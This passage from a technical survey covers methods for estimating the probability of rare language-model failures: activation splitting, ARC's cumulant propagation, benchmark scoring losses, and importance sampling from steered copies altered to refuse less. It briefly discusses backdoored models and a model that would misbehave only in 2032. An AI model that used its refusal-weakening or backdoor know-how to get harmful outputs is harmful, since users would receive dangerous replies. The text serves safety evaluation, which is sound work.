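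1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts, record the activations just before the model's final normalisation, and whiten them.
2. As the prior, give each of the 512 whitened coordinates an independent Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.
3. Run multilevel splitting from 2,000 of the recorded activations, with 900 moves per activation in each round. To score an activation, put it through the end of the model.

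A Student-t distribution looks like a Gaussian in the middle but has heavier tails. Under this prior, a coordinate has about a one in 1,100 chance of exceeding 6, compared with one in a billion under a standard Gaussian.

Each move proposes

u′ = u + hg + √(2h) ξ,

where ξ is random Gaussian noise, h sets the step size, and g is the gradient of the logarithm of the prior. For a coordinate with value u, the gradient is −6u/(5 + u²). The algorithm rejects any u′ that scores below the level and applies the usual accept-or-reject check to the rest.

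The gradient here comes from the prior alone, so the method never backpropagates through the whole model. It pulls activations back towards ordinary values, and only the rising levels push them towards failure, whereas in the method of Tit and colleagues the gradient itself pushes images towards failure. Because the prior has heavy tails, the pull is weak far from the centre. At u = 6 it is about 0.9, compared with 6 for a Gaussian prior.

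Parulekar and Liu chose the prior and the type of move using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which naive sampling can measure. They compared configurations by tuning loss, which measures how far the estimates are from the known probabilities. The loss was a median of 5.12 times higher with a Gaussian prior than with the matching Student-t prior, and a median of 2.10 times higher with random-walk moves than with gradient-guided ones, even though the random walk made twice as many moves.

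In a test on hard cases, priors with heavier tails produced fewer severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu used twelve tokens and prompts made of hexadecimal characters, and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. There were eleven with a Gaussian prior, six with 10 degrees of freedom, one with 5 and none with 3 (fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails). The choice made much less difference with two other types of prompt, so the best setting depends on the input distribution, and a tester who doesn't know the true probabilities can't easily tell which to use.

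The method's prior still treats the 512 coordinates as independent. When Parulekar and Liu used a prior in which extreme values tend to occur together, the one remaining severe underestimate at 5 degrees of freedom disappeared. This result covers only one token, but it fits their view that the prior causes most of the underestimates. Slow moves are a less likely cause, because the scores lost most of their correlation within 9 to 13 moves in the runs they examined.

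Even with perfect moves, splitting only gives the failure probability under the prior. The samples may drift to activations that no prompt can produce, and QLD's synthetic vectors have the same problem. A positive estimate from activations therefore doesn't prove that any input makes the model fail, whereas a positive estimate from splitting on images does.

GA-AMLS is also slow. It takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token, and three to seven times as long as Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods.

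Neither QLD nor GA-AMLS would be likely to catch Hilton's model that misbehaves in 2032. If none of the sampled documents makes the model behave as if it were 2032, the recorded activations may contain no trace of what it would do then, and both methods would extrapolate from its normal behaviour. When a listener asked why QLD counts as a method that looks inside the model, Hilton answered that the methods ARC hopes to develop would use the intermediate layers much more.

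### ARC's case for deductive estimates

Hilton distinguishes between inductive and deductive estimates of how a model behaves. Sampling is inductive. If a model gives a large output on one input, the tester assumes that whatever caused it will also apply to other inputs, without knowing what the cause is. A deductive estimate has to identify the cause. The coin-flip argument for the hash function and the calculation for the three neurons are both deductive.

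In 2025, ARC reorganised its research around outperforming random sampling, as Eric Neyman explains in *ARC progress update*. The work rests on a conjecture, which ARC calls the matching sampling principle, that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some deductive, or "mechanistic", algorithm can estimate it at least as well. The argument for it is that choosing carefully what to check should never be worse than checking at random. The conjecture is strong enough to imply, for instance, that one could estimate how often one chess program would beat another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

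An important qualification to the principle is that the algorithm may need "advice" about the network's structure. Hilton gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model. There may be no efficient way to detect a backdoor, but an algorithm that is told about it should be able to estimate how often it will be triggered. For a developer who suspects a backdoor, however, getting this advice is most of the problem. ARC hopes to get it from the record of how training produced the weights.

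Hilton acknowledges that ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and has not shown that the principle holds for realistic language models. Mechanistic estimates could be useful in practice because a developer could lower them by training, even for failures that nobody has found. ARC began with networks with random weights, because training has not yet given them any structure to discover.

### Cumulant propagation

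*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs, without running the network on any input. The networks are wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate between multiplying their inputs by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function, here ReLU, to each result. The weights are drawn at random once and then fixed.

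Part of this calculation is exact. If a neuron receives a Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output of its ReLU is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Sampling 10,000 inputs would estimate this average with a standard error of about 0.006. The next layer is harder because its inputs are not Gaussian. But each neuron sums many of them with random weights, so the sum is nearly Gaussian, and the algorithm tracks the small deviations.

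It describes the deviations by quantities called cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a set of activations are their means, the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and all higher ones are zero for a Gaussian. The user chooses the highest order K to track, and the algorithm goes through the network layer by layer:

1. At a matrix multiplication, update the cumulants exactly. With weights W, means m become Wm and a covariance matrix C becomes WCWᵀ. Higher orders follow the same pattern.
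2. At a ReLU, replace the function with a series of polynomials, calculate the new cumulants up to order K approximately, and drop the rest.
3. At the output, return the means.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this as alternating between "deduction", which carries out a step of the computation exactly, and "projection", which simplifies the result so that it doesn't grow too large.

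ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but a direct version is not accurate enough, as its error did not shrink when the networks got wider. Two different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, but a neuron's correlation with itself is 1 at any width, so terms in which the same neuron appears more than once need special treatment. With that treatment, the mean squared error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width.

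Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network to reach a mean squared error of ε², and each run takes about n² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that the fastest version of their method reaches the same error, up to a constant factor, in about n/ε² operations, which is n times faster. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough ε, and polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU.

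The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide. At that width, with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight hidden layers and K = 4, they did worse than sampling. The comparison counts arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that in running time the algorithms are often slower than sampling, because nobody has optimised them for the hardware.

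To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They used K = 3 and about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. The relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of 1/5,695. Naive sampling would need roughly six million runs for that accuracy, about a thousand times as many. So the method's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events than for ordinary averages.

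### From random to trained networks

Depth makes estimation harder even for random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power K. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, offered $100,000 in prizes for better methods of estimating average activations, saying that existing methods break down as networks get deeper. The contest's first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, lists methods such as cumulant propagation as "closed as a competitor" at that size.

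The second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. This lowers the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjecture is right, the error bound for K = 3 is 512 times smaller, so the survey's conclusion may not hold for wide, shallow networks.

Ignoring the higher-order cumulants does little harm in a wide random network. But training adjusts the weights together, so specific higher-order deviations can become important, such as a neuron that fires only when three others do. The algorithm has no way to identify which deviations to track. The methods also need an input distribution with a known formula, such as a Gaussian, and the distribution of documents does not have one.

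ARC proposes using advice that identifies which deviations matter and changes a little with each step of training. The advice might describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn at random, much as a good compression scheme separates pattern from noise. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a model could start by computing a one-way function of its own weights. The relevant structure might then lie in the function's output instead of in the weights.

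## Checking an estimate against known probabilities

Importance sampling, splitting and activation extrapolation can give probabilities for the same failure that differ by several orders of magnitude. To find out which is closest to the true probability, researchers need failures that are too rare to count within an estimator's computation budget but common enough to count directly with far more computation. Wu and Hilton built a benchmark of such failures, and Parulekar and Liu later reused it.

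### The benchmark

The benchmark uses three small language models with one, two and four layers. For each model and each of eight prompt distributions, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² random prompts, or about 4.3 billion, and recorded how often it output each token next. For each pair of model and distribution, they then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. With hexadecimal prompts, only 159 tokens fell in this range on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model, so they used all of those. This gave 5,926 probabilities to estimate.

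Each method is allowed about 2¹⁶ = 65,536 model runs per estimate. Naive sampling would nearly always return zero with that many runs, so the baseline is the best constant, a single number used as the estimate for every token in a set. This is slightly unfair to naive sampling at the top of the probability range, where it would get at least one hit about half the time.

The budgets are only roughly equal. MHIS, the random walk over whole prompts, uses 98,304 model runs, counting the steps it discards. MHIS and ITGIS, which changes the token probabilities at each position independently, also require gradients. To limit overfitting, Wu and Hilton developed all their methods on four of the distributions and tried the other four only after the methods were final. The results were qualitatively the same on both sets.

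### The Itakura–Saito loss

Ordinary squared error would be a poor way to score these estimates. Overestimating a probability of 10⁻⁵ by 10% would cost as much as giving 10⁻⁶ for a token whose true probability is 10⁻⁹, which is a thousandfold error. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss instead. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when q = p and depends only on the ratio of the two, so a tenfold error gives the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. Underestimates give a larger loss than overestimates by the same factor. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high.

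The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so an estimator minimizes its average loss by reporting the expected value of the probability. Suppose someone thinks a probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The expected loss is lowest for an answer of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, the average of the two. With squared error on a logarithmic scale, the best answer would be 10⁻⁷. A developer who multiplied 10⁻⁷ by the number of queries would underestimate the expected number of failures by a factor of about fifty.

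### The original scores

These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which recombines parts of recorded activations. Fitting a single Gaussian is hardly better than using a constant estimate. But even the best methods are imprecise. A loss of 1.48 is equivalent to overestimating every probability 11-fold or underestimating every one 3.8-fold. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors on a logarithmic scale, which on the four-layer model correspond to typical errors of 5-fold for MHIS and 14-fold for the best constant.

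ITGIS performs best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are less linear and respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS handles poorly.

One of the distributions fits this explanation well. Its prompts have the form "A for American R for Return C for crack", with random words, and end with a letter followed by "for". To continue the pattern, a model has to combine the last letter with the word that followed the same letter earlier. On these prompts, ITGIS has a lower loss than MHIS on the one-layer model, 0.80 against 1.23. On the four-layer model, the loss of MHIS falls to 0.55, while that of ITGIS rises to 2.30, not much better than a constant estimate. With Spanish prompts, however, ITGIS is still ahead on the four-layer model, with a loss of 1.66 against 2.19. Three models are also little evidence of a trend.

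### Estimates of zero

ITGIS and MHIS return exactly zero when none of the sampled prompts produces the target token. The Itakura–Saito loss is then infinite, because it divides by the estimate. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton replace every estimate x with

axᶜ + b,

and choose a, b and c to make the loss as small as possible. They fit these constants separately for each method and distribution, and they score each token using constants fitted to the others. An estimate of zero becomes b.

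Parulekar and Liu object that this fit needs the true probabilities, which a tester investigating a new failure does not have. Leaving out the token being scored keeps its true probability out of the fit, but the fit still uses the true probabilities of all the other tokens. A method that overestimated every probability by a factor of exactly 100 would get a perfect score, because the fit would set *a* to 0.01. A method that always returned zero would score about as well as the best constant.

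Their alternative is the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, which scores the estimates as they are. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p^(α−2−γ) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

The user chooses three constants:

- α determines how much more an underestimate costs than an overestimate. At α = 1.5 they cost about the same, and above that underestimates cost more.
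- ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the loss finite when q is zero.
- γ gives extra weight to rare events. At γ = 1, an event that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much, and at γ = 0 rarity makes almost no difference.

With α = 2 and the other two constants at zero, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5 instead, overestimating or underestimating by a factor of m gives a loss of 2(√m + 1/√m − 2).

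| Size of error | α = 2, too low | α = 2, too high | α = 1.5, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 100-fold | 94 | 3.6 | 16 |
| 1,000-fold | 992 | 5.9 | 59 |

Parulekar and Liu scored four methods this way with γ = 0, including their own GA-AMLS, which applies multilevel splitting to activations. They used a corrected version of QLD.

| Loss | Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
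|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 |
| | QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 |
| | ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| | MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| α = 2 | GA-AMLS | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| | QLD | 7.9 | 2,020 | 857 |
| | ITGIS | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| | MHIS | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS leads on two models and roughly ties with QLD on the third. The tie is mostly due to the hexadecimal prompts, where GA-AMLS scores 273 and QLD 66. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD leads on all three models. It usually overestimates, which is penalized lightly at α = 2, while a few severe underestimates can dominate the average for GA-AMLS. Parulekar and Liu conclude that a tester looking for catastrophic failures may prefer QLD, and one who wants to avoid false alarms may prefer GA-AMLS. But anyone can make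 an estimator more cautious by multiplying its results by a constant, so QLD's lead doesn't show that it is better at telling common failures from rare ones.

The importance sampling methods, which had the best scores after the fit, now come last by a wide margin, mostly because they often give estimates of zero. The loss for a zero depends on ε. At α = 2, Parulekar and Liu set ε to 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, which makes the loss about p/ε, or 3,000 for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ and 30 million for one with probability 10⁻⁵. When they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the comparison between QLD and GA-AMLS barely changed, but the losses of ITGIS and MHIS fell steeply as ε grew. The scores of these two methods therefore reflect how often they return zero more than how accurate they are when they find the failure.

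None of the four methods does well in absolute terms without a fit. If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, answering 10⁻⁷ for every token would score about 4.6 at α = 1.5. At α = 2, the best constants would score about 2.5 to 2.6, as in the original benchmark. These scores are lower than any average in the table. A tester would need to know the range of probabilities in advance to choose such a constant, and it would not distinguish one token from another. Still, the comparison suggests that the raw estimates are often wrong by a large factor.

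Yang and colleagues deal with zeros differently. They run an estimator many times on the same event, calculate |log₁₀(q/p)| for each run, and report the 95th percentile. A result of 1 means that 95% of the runs were within a factor of ten of the true probability. A zero counts as an infinite error, but the percentile stays finite as long as fewer than 5% of runs return zero, so they need no constant like ε. They advise against averaging the squared relative error, (q/p − 1)², because an estimate ten times too high scores 81, while an estimator that always returned zero would score only 1.

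### Errors in the reference values

The "true" probabilities are also estimates. With 2³² samples, a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times, so its estimate has a relative standard error of 48%. The error is 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷. These errors are small compared with those of the methods being tested, but they can matter when two methods perform similarly.

Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated the comparison without tokens that had fewer than 20 or 50 hits. At α = 1.5 and γ = 0, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently, especially on the two-layer model, because its advantage is largest for rare tokens. Among tokens with 50 to 200 hits, whose reference values are accurate to within about 14%, GA-AMLS leads on all three models, for example by 12 to 45 on the four-layer model. Among tokens with at least 2,000 hits (probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷), QLD leads on the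 two larger models.

A simple safeguard is to require a minimum number of hits. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026), which estimates how often a model produces particular short sequences of words, keeps only targets with at least 25 expected occurrences in its main comparison. This limits the relative standard error of the reference values to 20%, but it excludes the rarest events, which the estimators are meant for.

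For some events, one can calculate a precise reference probability without waiting for the event to occur. Yang and colleagues use the event that a chosen token appears somewhere in a reply of fixed length. At each position, the model computes a probability for that token, whether or not it then samples the token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability from each reply. If the token has probability 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten positions, one reply gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹ even though the token never appears. For their rarest events, with probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the relative standard error was about 1%.

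This check works for single tokens because the model outputs the probability of the next token, but not the probability that the finished reply will be harmful. Tests on single tokens can therefore show whether an estimator works, though harmful replies may be harder for it to find.

### Checks without a reference value

A tester rarely knows the true probability. Several checks are useful, but most are better at detecting a bad estimate than at confirming a good one.

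The easiest check is to repeat the estimate with new random numbers. If the runs disagree by orders of magnitude, or many return zero, none of them is reliable on its own. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times on each of 264 targets. The runs for a given target typically differed by less than a factor of 1.3, although many estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance of the error on a logarithmic scale. Comparing two methods that rely on different assumptions is more informative.

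For importance sampling, one can also calculate the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each sample. It equals the number of samples when all the weights are the same, and it approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. If one sample out of 1,000 has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0.001, the effective sample size is about 4, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one draw.

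But a large effective sample size can be misleading. In naive sampling every weight is the same, so the effective sample size equals the number of draws even if none of them fails. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they tested a method that makes extra copies of promising, partly written replies. A control version that grouped the replies at random had an effective sample size of 4,085, more than five times that of any other method in the comparison, yet 91.2% of its runs returned zero.

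Counting only the weights of failures avoids this problem. But Yang and colleagues point out that the observed weights can still look even when the true variance is arbitrarily large, because samples from the proposal may have missed other failures, such as those in the second failing region of the earlier photograph example.

Another check is to loosen the definition of failure until naive sampling can measure its probability, then compare that measurement with the method's estimate. If failure means a toxicity score of at least 5, a tester might lower the threshold until about one reply in 1,000 reaches it. A hundred thousand naive samples would then give about 100 hits and a relative standard error of about 10%.

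The tester also has to adapt the estimator to the easier threshold. Liu and colleagues tested two importance sampling methods with proposals designed for a score of 5, and both came within 8% of the reference value. When they reused the same samples for a threshold of 3, both estimates were about 60% too low, because the proposals concentrated on the most toxic replies and rarely produced milder ones. A tester who saw only the second result might wrongly reject a good estimate for the original threshold.

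An estimate that agrees with the known probability at an easy threshold also isn't guaranteed to be accurate at a hard one. Yang and colleagues tried a Markov chain method by Dorman and colleagues. It was accurate for moderately common events but found no hits for events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

Any comparison with naive sampling should allow for random error in the naive count. An exact binomial interval does this without assuming that the count is approximately Gaussian. Suppose there are 10 hits in 10,000 independent draws. The lower end of the 95% interval is the probability at which 10 or more hits would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the probability at which 10 or fewer would. The interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. The usual Gaussian formula gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.6 × 10⁻³, which is too low at both ends. With a single hit in 10,000 draws, the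 exact interval runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is too wide to rule out many estimates.

These intervals apply only to independent draws that each count as 0 or 1, so they don't cover importance sampling, where the weights vary, or splitting, where many samples are copies of one another. A small naive sample can still expose a serious underestimate from a faster method. If the method gives 10⁻⁸ and is correct, the chance of seeing any failure in 10,000 naive draws is only about one in 10,000. A single failure is therefore strong evidence that the estimate is too low, provided that a person has read the reply and confirmed the failure is real.

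## Estimating rare replies by sampling from an altered model

A safety-trained model may give a harmful reply to a prompt only once in 10,000 attempts, while a copy altered to refuse fewer requests gives one about half the time. The copy can therefore serve as the proposal for importance sampling. To estimate query risk, Angell and colleagues sample replies from the altered model and have a judge pick out the harmful ones. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

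Activation steering alters the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction linked to the behaviour in question. A strength setting controls how much the altered model differs from the original.

### The weight of a reply

The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so the weight is a product too, with one factor per token:

w(x) = Π p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

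where c is the prompt, p is the original model and q is the altered one.

Suppose that only two tokens matter. The first determines whether the model refuses or complies. The original model complies with probability 0.001 and the altered one with probability 0.5, so complying contributes a factor of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the model complies, the second token determines which of two harmful replies, A or B, it gives. The original model gives A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, while the altered model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%.

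| Reply | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.5 | 2.0 (not counted) |
| Harmful reply A | 0.0002 | 0.4 | 0.0005 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.0008 | 0.1 | 0.008 |

A thousand replies from the altered model contain about 400 of A and 100 of B. The estimate is (400 × 0.0005 + 100 × 0.008) / 1,000 = 0.001, which is correct. But 80% of it comes from B, which makes up only a fifth of the harmful replies in the sample. A sample of ten replies has a 35% chance of containing no B, and the estimate is then about a fifth of the correct value.

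Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts. After n replies, the squared relative error is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is the altered model's failure rate. The quantity χ² measures how much the two models differ in their mix of harmful replies, and it is zero if the mix is the same. Here r is 0.5 and χ² is 0.2²/0.8 + 0.8²/0.2 − 1 = 2.25, so the bracket is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 550 replies, compared with about 100,000 for naive sampling. Steering harder would reduce the first term by producing fewer refusals, but Angell and colleagues find that it also makes the altered model's replies less like the original's.

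### Small differences in a long reply

Real replies have hundreds of tokens, and the two models can differ slightly at each one. Suppose that after complying, the model chooses between two synonyms at every token, which has no effect on how harmful the reply is. The original model picks each synonym half the time, and the altered model picks them 60% and 40% of the time. Each token then multiplies the mean squared weight by

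0.5²/0.6 + 0.5²/0.4 ≈ 1.042.

Over 100 tokens the factor is 59, and over 500 tokens it is about 700 million. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to this factor.

In a 500-token reply, the altered model picks the less favoured synonym about 200 times, with a standard deviation of 11. The original model picks it about 250 times. Only a few in a million of the altered model's replies use it that often. A sample of a thousand of them will almost certainly contain no reply typical of the original model, and the estimate will usually be around ten times too low.

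### Mixing, handing over and choosing the settings

Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the altered model close to the original. The first is to mix the models' probabilities at every token:

q_mix = (1 − α) q + α p.

Since q_mix is at least αp, each token multiplies the weight by at most 1/α. With α = 0.5 that limit is 2 per token, but the weight of a 100-token reply could reach about 10³⁰. Picking one of the two models at random to write the entire reply would cap its weight at 2, but half the samples would then come from naive sampling.

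The second technique is to let the altered model write the first few tokens and the original model write the rest. Each token the original model writes contributes a factor of 1 to the weight. The table shows how both techniques affect the mean squared weight in the synonym example.

| Tokens in the reply | Altered model throughout | Equal mixture throughout | Altered model for 20 tokens, then original |
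|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 59 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 7 × 10⁸ | 150 | 2.3 |

Both techniques make harmful replies less common in the sample. An equal mixture complies about 25% of the time instead of 50%, and after a handover the original model may switch to refusing.

The tester therefore has to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the handover point together. Angell and colleagues do this with the cross-entropy method:

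1. Take a tenth of the requests and sample replies from altered models with randomly chosen settings.
2. Judge the replies and calculate the weight of each harmful one.
3. For every combination of settings on a grid, calculate the log probability of each of these harmful replies, and take the weighted sum.
4. Choose the combination with the highest sum.

This picks the altered model closest to the ideal proposal, which is the original model restricted to harmful replies. The same batch of replies can be used to compare every combination, so there is no need to sample from each one. But a kind of harmful reply missing from the batch doesn't influence the choice. Angell and colleagues also use one combination for all the requests in a test set, which may suit some requests poorly.

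### Tests against naive sampling

Angell and colleagues tested the estimator on the same 313 harmful requests and five models they had used in their repeated-sampling test. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted replies with the share of harmful replies among 10,000 naive ones. Most estimates were close to that share. According to the paper's abstract, the estimator needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can, for example, estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples.

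Computation falls by less than the number of samples, because both models have to process every reply to compute its weight. This roughly doubles the computation per sample, and the search for settings adds more. The judge still reads 10 to 20 times fewer replies, which matters if the judge is a large model or a person.

*Adversarial Examples as Rare Events* also tested two kinds of misbehaviour that can follow harmless questions, sycophancy and hallucination. The sycophancy questions included whether the model agreed that nine-to-five working was outdated, and the hallucination questions covered topics such as the mating habits of the "Pacific Tree Octopus", an invented animal. The tests used 20 questions for each behaviour and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy,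 the rarer behaviour.

These tests can't show whether the method works for much rarer failures, because the reference is too noisy. If the true query risk is 10⁻⁴, then 10,000 naively sampled replies contain one harmful reply on average, and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues leave out requests with a reference of zero, so the remaining references average 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. At a true risk of 10⁻⁵, about 90% of requests would drop out, and nearly all the others would have a reference of 10⁻⁴. A perfect estimator's results would then appear ten times too low.

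Some of the estimates are far below this range. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated query risk was 5.0 × 10⁻¹². The real risk may be that small, or the estimate may be too low because the altered model words its harmful replies in ways the original almost never would, and the sample missed likelier ways for the original to comply. Checking this by sampling directly from the original model would take trillions of replies.

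Liu and colleagues, who developed a competing method, ran the estimator on three requests to Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,024 samples per run and averaged five runs.

| Type of request | Naive reference | Average estimate | Harmful share of sampled replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% |

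The estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. A single naive run of the same size would have standard errors of about 19%, 16% and 62%, so importance sampling did worse than naive sampling here. The last column shows that the altered model gave harmful replies about as rarely as the original, or more rarely, so the weights added error without any increase in failures to offset it. This suggests a poor choice of settings more than a flaw in the estimator, but it also shows that the published saving depends on choosing them well.

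In another test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, a reference value based on only 13 toxic stories. The altered model produced toxic text in 45% of the sampled stories, and the estimates from 40 runs averaged 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the reference value's error. Individual runs were unreliable. Their estimates had a standard deviation of more than twice the average, and 11% were zero.

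### Training the altered model

Activation steering requires examples of the behaviour, and the search for settings requires some failures to guide it. Both may be hard to get when the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to fail more often, using a signal that is informative even before any failure occurs. If the failure is that a certain word appears in the reply, the signal is the probability the copy assigns to that word at each position.

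On its own, this training makes the copy fail in only a few ways, so Yang and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities. They strengthen the penalty whenever the weights become too uneven.

As described earlier, they can calculate precise reference values for such words, so they could test the method on events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. On GPT-2 Small, with 50-token replies and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 samples were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference value, compared with about 92 million for naive sampling. The method used around 950 times less computation than naive sampling, including the computation needed to train the copy.

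The gains were smaller for more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, with a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, the method needed 196 times fewer samples and 11 times less computation than naive sampling. For three more common words, with a probability of 0.66%, naive sampling took over a hundred times less computation because it required no training. The probability of harmful replies is harder to estimate because no single token's probability tracks harmfulness. Yang and colleagues suggest training on a step necessary for the failure, such as issuing a delete command when the failure is the destruction of important data.

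### Extrapolating from models that fail more often

In May 2026, a post on an online forum proposed measuring the failure rate of several models between the original and an altered copy, and extrapolating to the original. At each token, the intermediate model uses the logits

(1 − t) × original logits + t × altered logits,

where t = 0 gives the original model and t = 1 the altered one. The tester measures the failure rate at values of t where failures are common but still below 50%, plots its logarithm against t, and extends a straight line to t = 0. If 10% of replies fail at t = 0.8 and 1% at t = 0.6, for example, the line reaches 10⁻⁵ at t = 0.

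The method doesn't need weights, but extrapolation magnifies random error. With 1,000 replies at each of the two points, the standard error at t = 0 is a factor of about 3.7. More points and more replies would reduce this error.

The line may also not be straight. For any two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities changes linearly with t, but the failure rate adds up many replies whose probabilities change at different speeds. Suppose the original model fails in one way with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶ and in another with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the alteration makes only the first way more common. Wherever failures are common enough to measure, nearly all are of the first kind. Extending the line back to the original model then gives 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the true probability is 16 times higher. Importance sampling would have the same problem, because the altered model would almost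 never produce the second kind of failure.

The evidence in the post comes from Qwen3-4B and a copy altered to refuse less. The original model had refused each harmful request in the test 100 times out of 100, and the task was to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation separated these requests from the rest as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies. It also beat importance sampling, but the version tested had no mixing, handover or search for settings. The test shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but not that its probabilities are right, since estimates that were all a hundred times too high would have produced the same ranking.

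Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, test the probabilities directly. They start with a model and a version of it that developers have fine-tuned to write safer code. Subtracting the change in logits due to fine-tuning from the starting model's logits makes unsafe code common. Goodfire, an AI company, had earlier exaggerated the change that training makes in a model's logits to reveal rare behaviours, but had not estimated how rare they were.

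ALE needs only one point on the line because it can calculate the slope there from the failing replies. The slope of the log failure rate equals the average, over failing replies, of how fast each reply's log probability changes along the path. ALE computes these rates of change from both models' token probabilities. To choose the point, it first measures how far the replies drift from the starting model's, which requires no judge.

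With 1,024 judged replies per point, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count. The rarest replies had probabilities of a few in 100,000. The same judged replies can also be used for an importance sampling estimate. Reichherzer and colleagues ran a third method that chose its point by cross-entropy, as Angell and colleagues do. These are three of the harder cases, in which the model had to write the body of a function. Each number is the estimate divided by the direct count.

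| Direct count | Share of failures that the altered model also produced | Extrapolation | Importance sampling, same replies | Importance sampling, cross-entropy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
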